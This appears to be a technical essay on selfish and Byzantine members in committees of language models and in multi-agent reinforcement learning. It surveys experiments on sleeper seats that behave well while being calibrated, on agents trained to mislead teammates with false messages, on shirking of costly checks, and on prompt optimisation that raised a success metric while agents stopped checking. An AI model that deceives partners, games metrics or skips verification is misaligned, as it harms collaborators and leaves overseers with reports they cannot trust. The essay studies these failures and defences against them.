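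However, a Byzantine guarantee holds only for a limited number of corrupted members, and a selfish motive can affect every member at once. If five members vote wrong, the nine-voter committee has no protection left. This problem led Aiyer and colleagues to give selfish members their own category. Their protocol allows at most (n − 2)/3 Byzantine members and assumes that all the others are selfish, so in a group of eight, two members may do anything and the other six may act in their own interest.

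*FairLedger* (2019), a blockchain protocol for financial institutions, makes the same distinction. Only a small subset of the institutions can be Byzantine, but every institution may deviate if it benefits from doing so. The proof therefore has to show both that the protocol works when all the selfish institutions follow it and at most f others are Byzantine, and that following it is an equilibrium for the selfish institutions even with those f present. *BAR Games*, by Clement, Napper and colleagues, sets the same two requirements in its method for designing such protocols.

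Ford and Böhme accept that this approach can sometimes work in closed systems with strong identities, where contracts and lawsuits can deter members. Aiyer and colleagues assume such a system, in which a trusted authority decides who may join and each identity belongs to a known person or organisation. A developer who picks nine models for a grading panel is in a similar position, but a panel open to anyone with a deposit is closer to the cryptocurrencies.

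The selfish model is most useful when the same motive could affect more members than a Byzantine guarantee allows and the designer can cap what those members might gain. If the possible gains have no cap, the designer can't rely on incentives and has to limit how many members could have a stake. An open panel ruling on a heavily traded market may be unable to cap the gains or limit the number of members with a stake.

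### Experiments with saboteurs

Most experiments on corrupted members in groups of language models use saboteurs or artificial faults. In the five described here, no corrupted member has a private interest in one answer over another, though other experiments do test members with such an interest. The five show how much damage a bad member can do, and some also show how that damage differs from what a selfish member would choose.

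Berdoz and colleagues added between one and four saboteurs to eight honest agents, all running the larger of their two models, and ran each combination 25 times. Agreement collapsed with even one saboteur. The groups mostly ran out of time, which counted as a win under the saboteurs' instructions, and rarely settled on an invalid result. The stopping rule made stalling easier because it required two thirds of the group to vote to stop in the same round. If four saboteurs refused, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop at once.

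A selfish member that wanted a particular number to win would gain nothing from a timeout, so it would push for its number and then want the discussion to end quickly. Stalling helps a selfish member only if it prefers no decision, for example because the existing arrangement benefits it.

Merely warning honest agents about possible sabotage also made valid agreement less common. In groups without any saboteur, the larger model reached valid agreement in 75.4 percent of runs when the prompt did not mention Byzantine agents, and in 59.1 percent when it warned that some might be present. The follow-up paper *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) finds that agreement can fail even when fewer than a third of the members are Byzantine, but that adding classical filters for extreme proposals restores it when every agent can hear every other.

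In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an insider to prevent agreement. Three benign agents had ten rounds to gather at one position on a line, and the insider earned a reward for every round in which they still disagreed. The benign agents agreed in 95 percent of runs without an insider, 86 percent with one that was only prompted to disrupt them, and 83 percent with the trained one. With 500 runs per condition, the three-point difference between the two insiders could easily be chance. The benign agents were given ten different mixes of personalities, and the trained insider did more damage than the prompted one in only five of them.

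This insider is selfish in the mathematical sense that it maximises a payoff, but its payoff is the disruption itself, and it loses nothing if the other members discover it. Aiyer and colleagues give members that value harm to the system as an example of Byzantine members. Penalties could in principle deter such a member, but only by taking away something it values more than the harm.

### Persistent and rotating adversaries

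A saboteur that always lies can be easier to handle than one that lies half the time. In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, Stan and Napoletano (2026) studied panels of three language models that judged whether claims were true. They recorded which answer each model supported during the discussion, then corrupted the records of two of the three seats. In the *persistent* condition, they corrupted the same two seats on every claim. In the *rotating* condition, they picked two seats at random for each claim. The results below are for seats that always supported the wrong answer.

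| Aggregation rule | No corruption | Two persistent bad seats | Two rotating bad seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 73.4% | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| Votes weighted by each seat's record | 75.1% | 91.5% | 30.4% |

The weighted rule does better with two persistent liars than with none. It estimates each seat's reliability r from questions with known answers and, in simplified form, gives the seat's vote the weight log(r/(1 − r)). A seat that is right 80 percent of the time has a weight of 1.39. One that is right 20 percent of the time has a weight of −1.39, so its vote for YES counts as evidence for NO, and is just as informative as the first seat's vote. When the persistent liars lied only 40 percent of the time, the weighted rule scored 68.4 percent, because their votes carried little information. Rotation defeats the rule by giving all three seats the same record.

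This treatment fails against a selfish member with a narrow interest. In the nine-voter example, each selfish member is right 72 percent of the time overall, which gives it a weight of 0.94. The pair's wrong votes have a total weight of 1.89, which is enough to overturn a four-to-three lead for the right answer among the honest members (1.39) but not a five-to-two lead (4.16). The committee still needs at least five of the seven honest members to be right, so its accuracy on the affected questions is still 85.2 percent.

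The closest equivalent to a selfish member in Stan and Napoletano's work is a "sleeper", which behaves well on the calibration questions used to estimate reliability and turns hostile afterwards. They tested it by filling two of the three seats with language models that argued for wrong answers. Weighted voting was then right only 17 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for a plain majority, because it gave more weight to the seats with good records. When the hostile behaviour appeared in 20 percent of the calibration questions, weighted accuracy rose to 45 percent. To detect a selfish member, the calibration questions need to include some in which it has a stake, because a large set of harmless ones would only strengthen its reputation.

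### Flipped reports

Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, corrupted agents without giving them any motive. Their agents played a *stag hunt*, a game in which hunting stag earns more than the safe choice of hunting hare, but only if enough players join in. In the main version, five agents chose in turn, and the hunt succeeded if at least three chose stag. Each stag hunter received 4 if the hunt succeeded and 0 if it failed, while each hare hunter always received 2. A program reversed each corrupted agent's choice, so the other agents saw the reversed choice and the game carried it out.

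The hunt succeeded 97.2 percent of the time when one agent in five was corrupted, but only 12.3 percent of the time when four in five were. Most of this drop came directly from the program reversing the agents' choices. Before the reversal, enough agents had chosen stag for the hunt to succeed in 77.8 percent of rounds, even at the highest level of corruption. If everyone picks stag and the program reverses three of the five choices, only two stag hunters remain and the hunt has to fail.

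Liu and colleagues also replaced the corrupted agents' choices with random ones. In matched games with three of the models, the hunt succeeded in 82.2 percent of first rounds when the choices were random and 61.1 percent when they were reversed. This matches the gap between coin-flippers and constant liars in the nine-voter example, but by the third round the success rate was 71.0 percent in both cases.

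A selfish player would not choose this kind of corruption. When corruption changes one agent's choice from stag to hare and the other four still hunt stag, the hunt succeeds, but that agent gets 2 instead of 4. Once enough choices change, the corruption harms everyone, including the corrupted agent.

### Does the stag-hunt defector serve itself?

The adversary that looks most selfish in these experiments is in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026). Four agents play a stag hunt for five rounds. Before each choice, every agent broadcasts one non-binding word. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10. Anyone who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the others do, and anyone who hunts stag while another player hunts hare gets 0. The adversary always broadcasts "stag" and then hunts hare. Another agent, reasoning about this betrayal, concluded that the adversary was willing to defect "for personal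 gain".

The payoffs do not support that reading. If q is the probability that all three other agents hunt stag, hunting stag earns an average of 10q points and hunting hare earns 3, so a selfish agent should hunt hare only when q is below 0.3. In the first round with an adversary present, 98 percent of the other agents' choices were stag. If these choices were independent, all three would hunt stag about 94 percent of the time, and the adversary would average about 9.4 points by hunting stag too. It hunts hare instead and gets 3. Over the whole game it earns 3 points a round, while agents in groups without an adversary averaged 8.0.

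From the second round on, hunting hare does make sense, because the others' rate of choosing stag falls to 43 percent and all three would choose it only about 8 percent of the time. But the adversary caused that fall. Its lie doesn't help it either, because hare yields 3 even if nobody believes the broadcast. The adversary is a fixed script with no payoff to maximise, while the other agents' prompts tell them that their only objective is to maximise their personal score.

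Some of those agents pursued that objective badly. Models from the Mixtral and DeepSeek families usually switched permanently to hunting hare after the first betrayal and earned 2.42 points a round. Qwen and Llama models often kept hunting stag, which could not succeed while the adversary was present, and earned 0.45. An agent told to be selfish may not find its best response, even in a game this simple.

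El Mir and colleagues also tested an adversary that defects at random half the time. It earned 2.64 points a round, 11 percent more than the 2.37 its partners earned, and they describe it as extracting a surplus from the others' cooperation. But it beat its partners mainly by lowering their earnings, since its own were less than the 3 it could have secured by always hunting hare and far below the 8.0 of the undisturbed groups.

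Always defecting could still be a selfish strategy for a member whose payoff is its lead over the others. The adversary earns 3 this way while its partners average 1.5, whereas nobody has a lead when all four hunt stag. A developer who ranks agents by score and keeps only the top one would create that payoff.

A member that cares only about its own score would betray the others only if the game rewarded it. Suppose hunting hare paid 12 whenever the other three hunted stag, and 3 otherwise. A member that said "stag" but hunted hare would then gain 2 extra points in any round where the others believed it. But doing this in the first round would destroy their trust, and the member would earn about 12 + 4 × 3 = 24 points over the five rounds. If the others kept cooperating until they saw a betrayal, it could instead earn 52 by hunting stag for four rounds and hare in the fifth, and it would look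 exactly like an honest member until that last round.

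## Will selfish members do the work of checking?

A selfish member can damage a committee even if it never prefers a wrong answer. Suppose several models must decide whether to approve a piece of software. Testing it properly takes an hour of computing, and each model's owner pays for the tests that model runs. A wrong approval hurts everyone, but a member that runs the tests bears their full cost. A member may therefore skip the tests, vote to approve and rely on the others to check. This is *shirking*, and a member that benefits from the others' checks without making its own is *free-riding*.

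A lying member misreports to get a result it gains from, while a shirking member would like the committee to be right but votes without checking. The shirking member's votes are hard to tell from careful ones, because if most of the software is fine, most blind approvals are correct.

### When is a check worth its cost?

A member's vote is *pivotal* if the others are evenly split, so that it decides the result. Let p be the probability of this, L the member's own loss from a wrong decision and C the cost of checking. If checking turns a wrong vote into a right one, a selfish member checks only if

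p × L > C.

Checking usually helps less than that, since a blind vote may be right by luck. If a member is right 80 percent of the time when it checks, as in the nine-voter committee, and flips a coin when it doesn't, checking adds 30 percentage points to its accuracy. The condition then becomes 0.3 × p × L > C. The table uses L = 100 and C = 1, and assumes that all the other members check.

| Members | Chance that the others tie | Value of one member's check |
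|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 9.6 |
| 9 | 4.6% | 1.4 |
| 25 | 0.08% | 0.02 |
| 101 | about 2 in 100 billion | almost nothing |

In committees of three and nine, members gain more from checking than the 1 point they lose by doing it, so everyone checking is an equilibrium. In a committee of 25, everyone checking is no longer an equilibrium, but some members still check, because if the other 24 all flipped coins, they would tie 16 percent of the time and a check would be worth 4.8 points. In equilibrium, 14 members check and 11 flip coins. Going from nine selfish members to 25 therefore lowers the committee's accuracy from 98.0 to 96.8 percent, although 25 members who all checked would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

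This assumes that each member loses 100 points from a wrong decision, however many members there are. If the members instead split a fixed loss, each one has even less reason to check in a larger committee.

### The committee-blockchain game

Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues, in *Committee-based Blockchains as Games Between Opportunistic players and Adversaries*, study shirking in committees that also have hostile members. A blockchain is a shared record that grows by one block of transactions at a time. In their model, a committee of n members decides which block comes next. Members take turns proposing a block, and each of the others decides whether to check that it is valid and whether to vote for it. The committee accepts the block if it gets at least ν votes. Otherwise, the next member proposes one.

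Checking a block costs C and sending a vote costs c. If the committee accepts a block, each member that voted for it earns R. If that block is invalid, every selfish member loses κ whether it voted or not, because the blockchain's reputation suffers and its currency loses value. The costs and rewards satisfy

κ > R > C > c > 0.

Up to f̄ members are hostile. They know who the other hostile members are, coordinate perfectly and ignore their own costs. They most want an invalid block, then no block at all. The model assumes that f̄ is smaller than both ν and n − ν, so the hostile members cannot pass a block alone or stop the others from passing one.

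Under the prescribed protocol, every member checks each block and votes only for valid ones. Suppose there are ten members, at most two of them hostile, and a block needs six votes to pass, with κ = 40, R = 10, C = 4 and c = 1. If everyone else follows the protocol, an invalid block gets at most two votes. A selfish member that votes without checking raises this to three, still short of six. Valid blocks pass either way. Skipping the check therefore saves 4 points and risks at most 1 point on a wasted vote, so following the protocol is not an equilibrium. The same holds whenever the threshold ν is greater than f̄ + 1, where f̄ is the maximum number of hostile members.

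Now suppose that every selfish member votes blindly and that one block in five is invalid. A blind voter can expect 10 − 1 − 0.2 × 40 = 1 point. A member that checks cannot stop an invalid block, which still gets nine votes. It loses the same 8 points on average, pays 4 for the check and earns its net reward of 9 only on valid blocks, for a total of 0.8 × 9 − 4 − 8 = −4.8. Voting blindly is therefore an equilibrium. (It also requires C to be at most κ/(n − 1), so that selfish proposers build valid blocks instead of passing up their turn.)

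In this equilibrium, a single hostile member can get an invalid block accepted just by waiting for its turn to propose one. A Byzantine guarantee of safety would cover so few hostile members, but only if the other members do their work.

In another equilibrium, nobody votes. A member who voted alone would lose 1 point without reaching the threshold, so nobody starts voting and no block ever passes. The protocol could ease this problem by refunding the cost of voting, because votes are visible, but it cannot refund the cost of checking, because nobody can see whether a member has checked. Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues contrast their game with an analysis of the Algorand blockchain that assumes the work is observable. In that analysis, the protocol can reward only those members who do the work, and everyone follows the rules even though no single member can change the outcome.

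### Making checks matter

Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues propose excusing some members from checking. Only members numbered up to n − ν + f̄ + 1 check, and the others vote without checking. In the ten-member example, members 1 to 7 check and members 8 to 10 do not. An invalid block can then get two votes from hostile members and three from the excused members, one short of the threshold. If one of the checkers also votes without checking, the block may pass.

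Suppose exactly two members, chosen at random, are hostile. For a selfish checker, the chance that the first proposer is hostile and the other hostile member is not among the three blind voters is 2/9 × 5/8, or about 14 percent. The checker's expected loss from skipping the check is 0.14 × 40 = 5.6 points, more than the 4 points it saves. Checking is still better by about one point after including the rewards and the points lost to a second round. After two rejected blocks, members know that both hostile members have already proposed, and nobody needs to check any more.

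The other suggestion is to lower the threshold to f̄ + 1, which is three votes here. Every selfish member's check then matters, since two hostile votes and one careless one are enough to accept an invalid block. Raising the threshold makes each careless approval less dangerous and so weakens the incentive to check. With a threshold of eight, a valid block may need every selfish member's vote, but one careless vote for an invalid block only takes it from two votes to three. *Rationals vs Byzantines in Consensus-based Blockchains* (Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues, 2019), which studies an earlier version of the game, points to another danger of high thresholds, that members may fail to coordinate and never accept anything.

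Both changes reduce the committee's safety margin. If all its selfish members checked, the ten-member committee with a threshold of six could reject invalid blocks even with five hostile members. With either change, three hostile members can be enough to get an invalid block accepted. The incentive to check also depends on what members expect. If they are sure that only one member is hostile, an invalid block gets at most four votes under the first change, and skipping the check is safe again. Neither change removes the equilibrium in which everyone votes blindly. The new instructions give members a better equilibrium to coordinate on, but a member that expects the others to ignore the instructions should ignore them too.

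### Do language models pay to check?

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether models will pay for information that mainly helps someone else. Economists use *moral hazard* to mean the temptation to skimp on effort that others cannot see. In the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, each agent must choose among several options with visible values, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only another agent can find out which one. That agent can either answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35 or pay 0.10 to learn which option is unsafe, and can then post an anonymous warning. Finally, each agent picks an option, earning 0.15 if it picks the most valuable safe one and another 0.50 if everyone does.

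If agents always pass on what they learn and use the warnings they get, two agents face these payoffs:

| | Partner queries | Partner takes the easy reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent queries** | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| **Agent takes the easy reward** | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

This is another stag hunt. It is an equilibrium for both agents to query, and also for both to take the easy reward. An agent does better by querying only if its partner queries more than 90 percent of the time. The team reward requires every agent to query, so an agent shirks because it doubts that the others will, whereas a member in the blockchain game shirks because it expects the others to have done the work.

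Malenfant tested 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and four commercial ones. The commercial models varied widely:

| Model | Queried | Team succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% | 77.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51.1% | 22.2% |
| Fable 5 | 26.7% | 0% |

Eight of the open-weight models never succeeded, and the best open-weight model succeeded 27.3 percent of the time. Much of this failure was due to incompetence. Gemma-2-2B queried 78 percent of the time but rarely got a useful warning to its partner, and Mistral NeMo usually broke the game's format.

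The stronger models, Sol and Opus, queried less when a query cost more. At a cost of 0.40, Sol's query rate fell to 4.4 percent and Opus's to 13.3 percent. But neither behaved like a purely selfish player. Above a cost of 0.15, an agent does better by taking the easy reward even if its partner queries, yet at 0.20 Sol still queried 78 percent of the time and Opus 53 percent. Below a cost of 0.30, both agents are better off if both query, and the two models' behaviour followed this threshold more closely than the selfish one of 0.15.

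To isolate the selfish motive, Malenfant scripted the partner so that a query always led to team success, then varied the agent's share of the team reward. Querying raises the agent's payoff only if its share exceeds 0.35 plus the query cost, or 0.45 when the cost is 0.10. Sol never queried just below this threshold and always queried just above it. Fable queried in 97.9 percent of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff, and Opus in 46.3 percent, although both had worked out the payoffs correctly. In their explanations, they sometimes gave priority to protecting the partner. Fable rarely queried in the ordinary game, so its generosity here does not reliably predict its behavior elsewhere.

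The models differed more in larger groups. As the group grew from two agents to ten, Opus's query rate fell from 90.0 to 14.7 percent, while Sol's fell only from 100 to 96 percent. In a group of ten, a selfish agent should query only if it expects each of the other nine to query at least 98.8 percent of the time, so Opus moved in the direction the theory predicts. Even Sol's groups of ten succeeded only 69 percent of the time, because a single missed query makes the whole group fail.

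### Training members to check

Training sometimes helped. Fine-tuning on scripted examples of querying, warning and choosing raised SmolLM3-3B's success rate from 0.9 to 64.7 percent. Reinforcement learning alone barely changed it.

Malenfant also used GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a model's prompt to raise its score. Muse's success rate rose from 22.2 to 100 percent, but its query rate fell from 51.1 to 0.3 percent. A designer who looked only at the success rate would have missed that the team's members had almost stopped checking. In the standard game the unsafe option was always the one with the highest visible value, and the new prompts instructed the model to pick the second highest. When the unsafe option no longer depended on the values, success fell to 12.5 percent, and when the option with the lowest value was unsafe, it fell to zero.

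Malenfant's own method, CREDIT, tests each prompt on sets of games that look identical but hide different unsafe options, so no fixed guess can work in all of them. It gives a query credit only if the query improves the result in every version after its cost is subtracted. With prompts from CREDIT, Muse queried every time and succeeded in all three settings. OLMo-7B, a smaller model, queried almost every time in the standard game but succeeded only 42 percent of the time, because warnings were often misdirected or unused. The method can also produce too much checking. In the setting where the lowest-valued option was unsafe, Opus queried every time, although none of its queries improved on the best result it could have had without one.

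### Hidden effort as a principal-agent problem

Economists study hidden effort as part of the *principal-agent problem*, in which a principal delegates work to an agent that knows more about the work and may want something else. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that systems of language models have this problem. A supervising model hands out tasks and combines the answers, but it does not see everything its sub-agents read and did. If it inspected everything, there would be little point in delegating. Rauba et al. distinguish hidden action, such as shirking after accepting a task, from hidden information, such as an agent concealing its true abilities or aims before it gets the task.

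Their example of hidden action is a miner whose employer cannot see how hard he works. A find is worth either $500 or $2,000, and hard work raises the chance of the larger one from one third to two thirds, but the effort is as bad for him as losing $10. On a fixed wage he shirks, and the employer can expect $1,000. With a $100 bonus for a large find, hard work raises his expected pay by about $33, so he works hard, and the employer can expect about $1,433 after paying the bonus.

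One objection is that language models may not maximise any payoff, so a contract designed for a rational miner may not influence them. Rauba and colleagues reply that developers train and deploy these models to optimise objectives, which makes it more natural to assume that models maximise a payoff than that people do. Malenfant's results support this assumption for Sol, which switched almost exactly where its payoff did. The assumption fits Fable less well, because Fable understood its payoffs but mostly ignored them. Before relying on incentives, a designer would have to test whether a particular model responds to them, and the result may change with the set-up.

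A bonus also has to depend on a result that someone can observe. The employer eventually sees the gold, but a committee may rule on questions whose right answer nobody ever learns. The committee can still reward members for agreeing with one another, but a lazy member can then earn the reward by copying.

### Copying instead of computing

*YODA* (Das, Ribeiro and Anand, 2018) describes a system designed to prevent this. Blockchains normally make every participant run every program, which is too slow for heavy computations. YODA instead gives the job to a small, randomly chosen group. Each member submits a *digest*, a short code that depends on the result. If the digests don't settle which result is correct, another group repeats the job in a new round. The system allows for Byzantine members and assumes the rest are "quasi-honest", meaning they skip the computation if and only if they expect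 to earn more that way.

A member of a later group could copy a digest from an earlier round, and if that digest was wrong, the copy would make the wrong result look better supported. YODA therefore changes the correct digest in every round. The program stops at pseudorandom points, and each time the member combines a running code with a fingerprint of the program's current state. Each round has a new starting code and new stopping points, so a member has to run the program to obtain the new code. The final result stays the same, so the system can still compare answers across rounds. The stopping points grow further apart as the program runs, which keeps the extra work small.

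In each round, every member mixes its digest with its own secret number and submits the scrambled result. Members reveal their digests and secret numbers only after the deadline, so they can't read each other's answers in time to copy them.

Each member also puts down a deposit D, which it loses if its result differs from the winning one or if too few others in its round submitted the same code. A correct answer earns R. Let c₁ be the cost of computing, c₂ the cost of trying to copy, γ the chance that a copier guesses the new code and β the chance that the system accepts a wrong result. Computing pays better than copying if

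R + D > (c₁ − c₂) / ((1 − β)(1 − γ)).

For example, let R = 10, D = 50, c₁ = 6 and c₂ = 1, with β close to zero. Computing earns 4 points. If the digest never changed, copying would earn 9. If a copier has a 1 percent chance of guessing the new code, it loses about 50 points on average.

Members of the same group could still agree on a made-up code, and the system would reward them if they formed a large enough majority of the group. Das and colleagues make this harder by keeping membership secret. Colluders then need costly cryptographic proofs to find one another, and they cannot tell whether a partner is Byzantine. But if they could be sure of having enough members, they would profit from colluding whenever it cost less than the computation.

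Committees of language models can easily hide votes until the deadline, but they cannot easily use changing digests. These require every correct run of a program to pass through exactly the same states, and two models can reach the same sound verdict by different reasoning. A yes-or-no verdict is also easy to guess. If 95 percent of the work a panel reviews is good, and the panel usually judges it correctly, a member that approves everything will match the verdict about 95 percent of the time. With the same rewards and costs, it earns 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 − 1 = 6 points, compared with 4 for doing the work. For checking to earn more than approving everything, the deposit would have to rise from 50 to more than 90, and it would have to be larger still if errors were rarer.

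## What do agents learn when one is trained to serve only itself?

The committee members in the previous section skipped checks because doing so gave them a higher payoff, and a designer could predict this by comparing payoffs. Agents trained by *reinforcement learning* do not have to make that comparison. They try actions, and training makes the ones that earned more reward more likely. If a developer rewards one team member only for its own success, that member may therefore learn to mislead the others, even though nobody told it to.

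Blumenkamp and Prorok gave an early demonstration in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Their agents move around a grid, see only their surroundings and send each other messages. Each message is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from what the agent sees. Blumenkamp and Prorok first trained a whole team to maximise its total reward, and the agents developed a shared code during this training. They then froze every agent except one and retrained that one to maximise only its own reward.

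They used three tasks:

- In *coverage*, six agents explore a grid with obstacles. An agent earns 1 point for each cell that no agent has entered before.
- In *split coverage*, six agents start in the left half of a grid, but only cells in the right half earn points.
- In *path planning*, sixteen agents travel through a small warehouse to assigned goals. Two agents cannot occupy the same cell, and an agent earns 1 point for each time step it spends at its goal.

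Each cell in the table gives the average return of the cooperative agents, followed by the return of the selfish agent if there is one. A "silent" selfish agent cannot send messages.

| Task | Original team | Selfish agent silent | Selfish agent sending | After the team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.1 | 58.6, 45.5 | 45.6, 103.7 | 60.8, 32.9 |
| Split coverage | 52.9 | 47.5, 27.6 | 34.8, 90.9 | 50.8, 10.4 |
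| Path planning | 29.1 | 28.0, 17.8 | 8.9, 37.7 | 27.1, 5.6 |

In coverage, the team's average falls from 67.1 to 45.6, while the selfish agent reaches 103.7. The fall is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the grid has about 346 free cells and each gives a reward only once, so six agents can average at most about 58. The 67.1 may come from dividing the team's total by five. A safer comparison is between the two middle columns, which differ in whether the selfish agent can send messages. Its messages lower each teammate's return by 13 points and more than double its own.

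To find out what the selfish agent was sending, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network to reconstruct an agent's surroundings from its messages. The reconstructions were accurate for the cooperative agents, but for the selfish agent they showed false information about which cells it had covered or where its goal was. This gave its teammates a wrong picture of the total area covered, which presumably sent them to the wrong places. Language models can mislead their partners in a similar way without retraining. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the only agent that knew the map overstated the value of poor cells, and its partner chose those and left it the good ones.

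### Who pays for the selfish agent's gain?

In the two coverage tasks, the false messages mostly moved points from one agent to another. In split coverage, the selfish agent gained 63.3 points by sending messages, and its five teammates together lost 63.5. The group still covered almost the same area, so a designer who measured only that would have missed the shift.

In path planning, by contrast, the selfish agent gained 19.9 points while its fifteen teammates lost 19.1 each. That is about 287 points in total, or more than 14 for each point it gained. Its training put no weight on their losses, so it got no reward for choosing a less destructive way to reach its goal. A selfish member can therefore do far more damage than it gains, and a designer cannot assume that a member with little at stake will do only minor harm.

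The experiment made manipulation easier by giving the training method access to the teammates' frozen networks. The method used them to calculate how the selfish agent's messages changed its teammates' actions, and adjusted the messages accordingly. The owner of one agent on a committee usually has no such access to the other members, unless they run on models whose weights anyone can download. Even with this access, the selfish agent trained for longer than the original team had. It trained for 40 million time steps in coverage, compared with the team's 20 million, and for 15 million in split coverage, compared with 2 million.

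### Selfishness or malice?

Two further experiments help distinguish a selfish agent from a saboteur. In one, Blumenkamp and Prorok removed the competition by dividing the grid into two halves with no way through, with the selfish agent alone in the left half and the team in the right. Messages could still cross. The returns were the same whether or not the selfish agent could send messages. When they put it in the same half as the team, it learned to mislead the others as before.

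The selfish agent tried to disrupt the team only when its teammates were taking cells it could have had, whereas a saboteur would have tried from either side of the wall. This doesn't mean that the selfish agent was honest when there was no competition, because the team had no use for information from the left half. If the team had needed some, the agent would have been a free-rider, since training on its own reward would have given it no reason to share.

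The result suggests checking whether a committee's members compete for the same reward. If they split a fixed reward according to how often each member's answer wins, one member's success reduces what the others receive. A member can then gain by misleading the others, even if it has no other reason to favor a particular answer.

In the other experiment, Blumenkamp and Prorok let the team resume training with the selfish agent present. The cooperative agents recovered most of their losses, as the last column of the table shows. The selfish agent's messages had helped it only while the others trusted them, and it now scored lower than it had when silent, with 32.9 instead of 45.5 in coverage and 5.6 instead of 17.8 in path planning.

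The 103.7 points therefore came from a best response to a team that could not react, and they are weak evidence of what would happen in equilibrium. A selfish agent that kept learning would have reason to change its messages once the old ones stopped working, and might become truthful if that was the only way to be believed. A saboteur would look for another way to do damage. Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides together to future work, so the team's recovery may not last if the selfish agent can keep learning too.

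Retraining is a practical defence for a developer who controls the whole team and notices the problem. A committee of off-the-shelf language models is more like the frozen team, because its members' weights don't change between decisions.

### An agent that ignores its neighbours

The selfish agent in those experiments had to learn which false messages worked. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a team that a selfish agent can take over just by ignoring what the other agents send, without making up any messages.

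In their setting, each agent sees its own reward but not the others' rewards, and the team's goal is to maximise the average. Each agent therefore keeps an estimate of the team's average reward, and another of the total reward the team can expect from each situation. The agents improve these estimates by sharing them with their neighbours. To see how this works, let agent i's estimate be a single number x_i and its own reward r_i. The agent first moves its estimate a little towards its own reward:

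y_i = x_i + α(r_i − x_i),

where α is a small step size. It then sends y_i to its neighbours and replaces its estimate with a weighted average of its own value and theirs:

new x_i = Σ_j c_ij y_j,

where c_ij is the weight agent i gives to agent j. This is the *consensus step*. It spreads information about everyone's rewards without revealing the rewards themselves.

Suppose five agents give each other equal weight. Four of them receive rewards of 8, 9, 11 and 12, and the fifth receives 2. If all five follow the procedure, they settle on the true average, 8.4. Now let the fifth agent keep learning from its own reward but skip the consensus step, which amounts to giving itself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. Its estimate settles at 2. The other four still average in its value every round, and they settle at

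x = (2 + 40α) / (1 + 4α).

With a step size of 0.1, x is 4.3, and with 0.01 it is 2.3. The learning algorithm shrinks the step size towards zero so that the estimates stop fluctuating, and x then approaches 2. This happens because the four agents' own rewards affect the estimate less and less, while the stubborn agent's value still counts for a fifth of every average they take.

Figura and colleagues prove that if a single agent skips the consensus step, every agent's estimates converge to values that fit only that agent's reward. The other agents then adjust their behaviour to serve its goal, even though they are following a procedure meant to serve the team's. The proof assumes that the estimates are linear functions of the agents' situation and actions, and that the communication network is connected on average.

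The argument doesn't depend on the stubborn agent's objective. An agent that skipped the consensus step because of a programming error would have the same power. Figura and colleagues call their adversary malicious, although its objective is simply its own reward. In their simulation, five agents on a 6-by-6 grid each had to reach a goal without colliding. Without an adversary, all five learned to do so. With one, the others gave up their own goals to help the adversary, and only the adversary reached its goal. Their help made it learn faster, but it would have reached its goal anyway.

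A debating committee has a similar weakness if its members keep moving towards one another's views and one member never moves, though this matters less if the debate lasts only a few rounds. If four members start at 10, the fifth stays at 2 and nobody brings new evidence, the four will be at 8.4 after one round and 6.1 after three if they each adopt the average of all five views every round.

### Trimming the extremes

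The usual remedy is for each agent to discard the H highest and H lowest values it receives, where H is the largest number of bad agents the designer expects. With H = 1, the four agents in the example discard the stubborn agent's value. Most of them also discard the value from the agent with a reward of 12, since it is the highest. For small step sizes they settle at about 9.3, the average of 8, 9 and 11, which is close to the honest agents' average of 10 but leaves out one honest agent's reward.

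Real estimates have many parameters, and a bad agent can distort them even when honest agents trim each parameter separately. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three honest agents whose rewards in a certain situation are 1, 2 and 3. One bad agent sends the same two parameters every round. Although the honest agents trim both, their estimate of the average reward rises above 3, which is more than any of them receives.

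Their own algorithm first reduces each neighbour's message to one number. All agents describe a situation with the same list of features, and an honest agent's learning step changes its parameters only in the direction those features set. The receiver can therefore measure how far the neighbour's parameters have moved in that direction, and treat the result as the neighbour's view of how wrong the current estimate is. It discards up to H of the highest and H of the lowest of these numbers, always keeping its own, and updates its estimate by the average of the rest. A bad agent can send any parameters, but they affect the update only through this one number.

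The guarantee for this algorithm has three main conditions:

- There are at most H bad agents.
- The network is well connected. For any two separate groups of agents, at least one group must contain an agent with 2H + 1 or more neighbours outside it. If every agent hears every other, this takes at least 4H + 1 agents, so five agents can cope with one bad one.
- The bad agents' behaviour eventually settles down, and changes more slowly than the honest agents' estimates.

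Under these conditions, the honest agents' behaviour converges near a local optimum for the honest team, and how near depends on how much their rewards differ. If they all receive the same reward, false messages have no lasting effect on their estimates. But the algorithm doesn't limit the bad agents' actions, so a selfish agent could still block a corridor or take cells. The honest agents only learn to do as well as they can in its presence.

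Figura and colleagues tested a version with neural networks, again with five agents on a 6-by-6 grid. They tried three kinds of bad agent. The greedy one followed its own reward and ignored its neighbours, the faulty one always sent the same parameters, and the strategic one sent estimates designed to make the others fail. Without trimming, the team performed badly against each of them. With H = 1, it learned well against all three, and trimming barely reduced performance when every agent was honest. The last condition seems less strict in practice, since the bad agents kept changing their behaviour during these tests.

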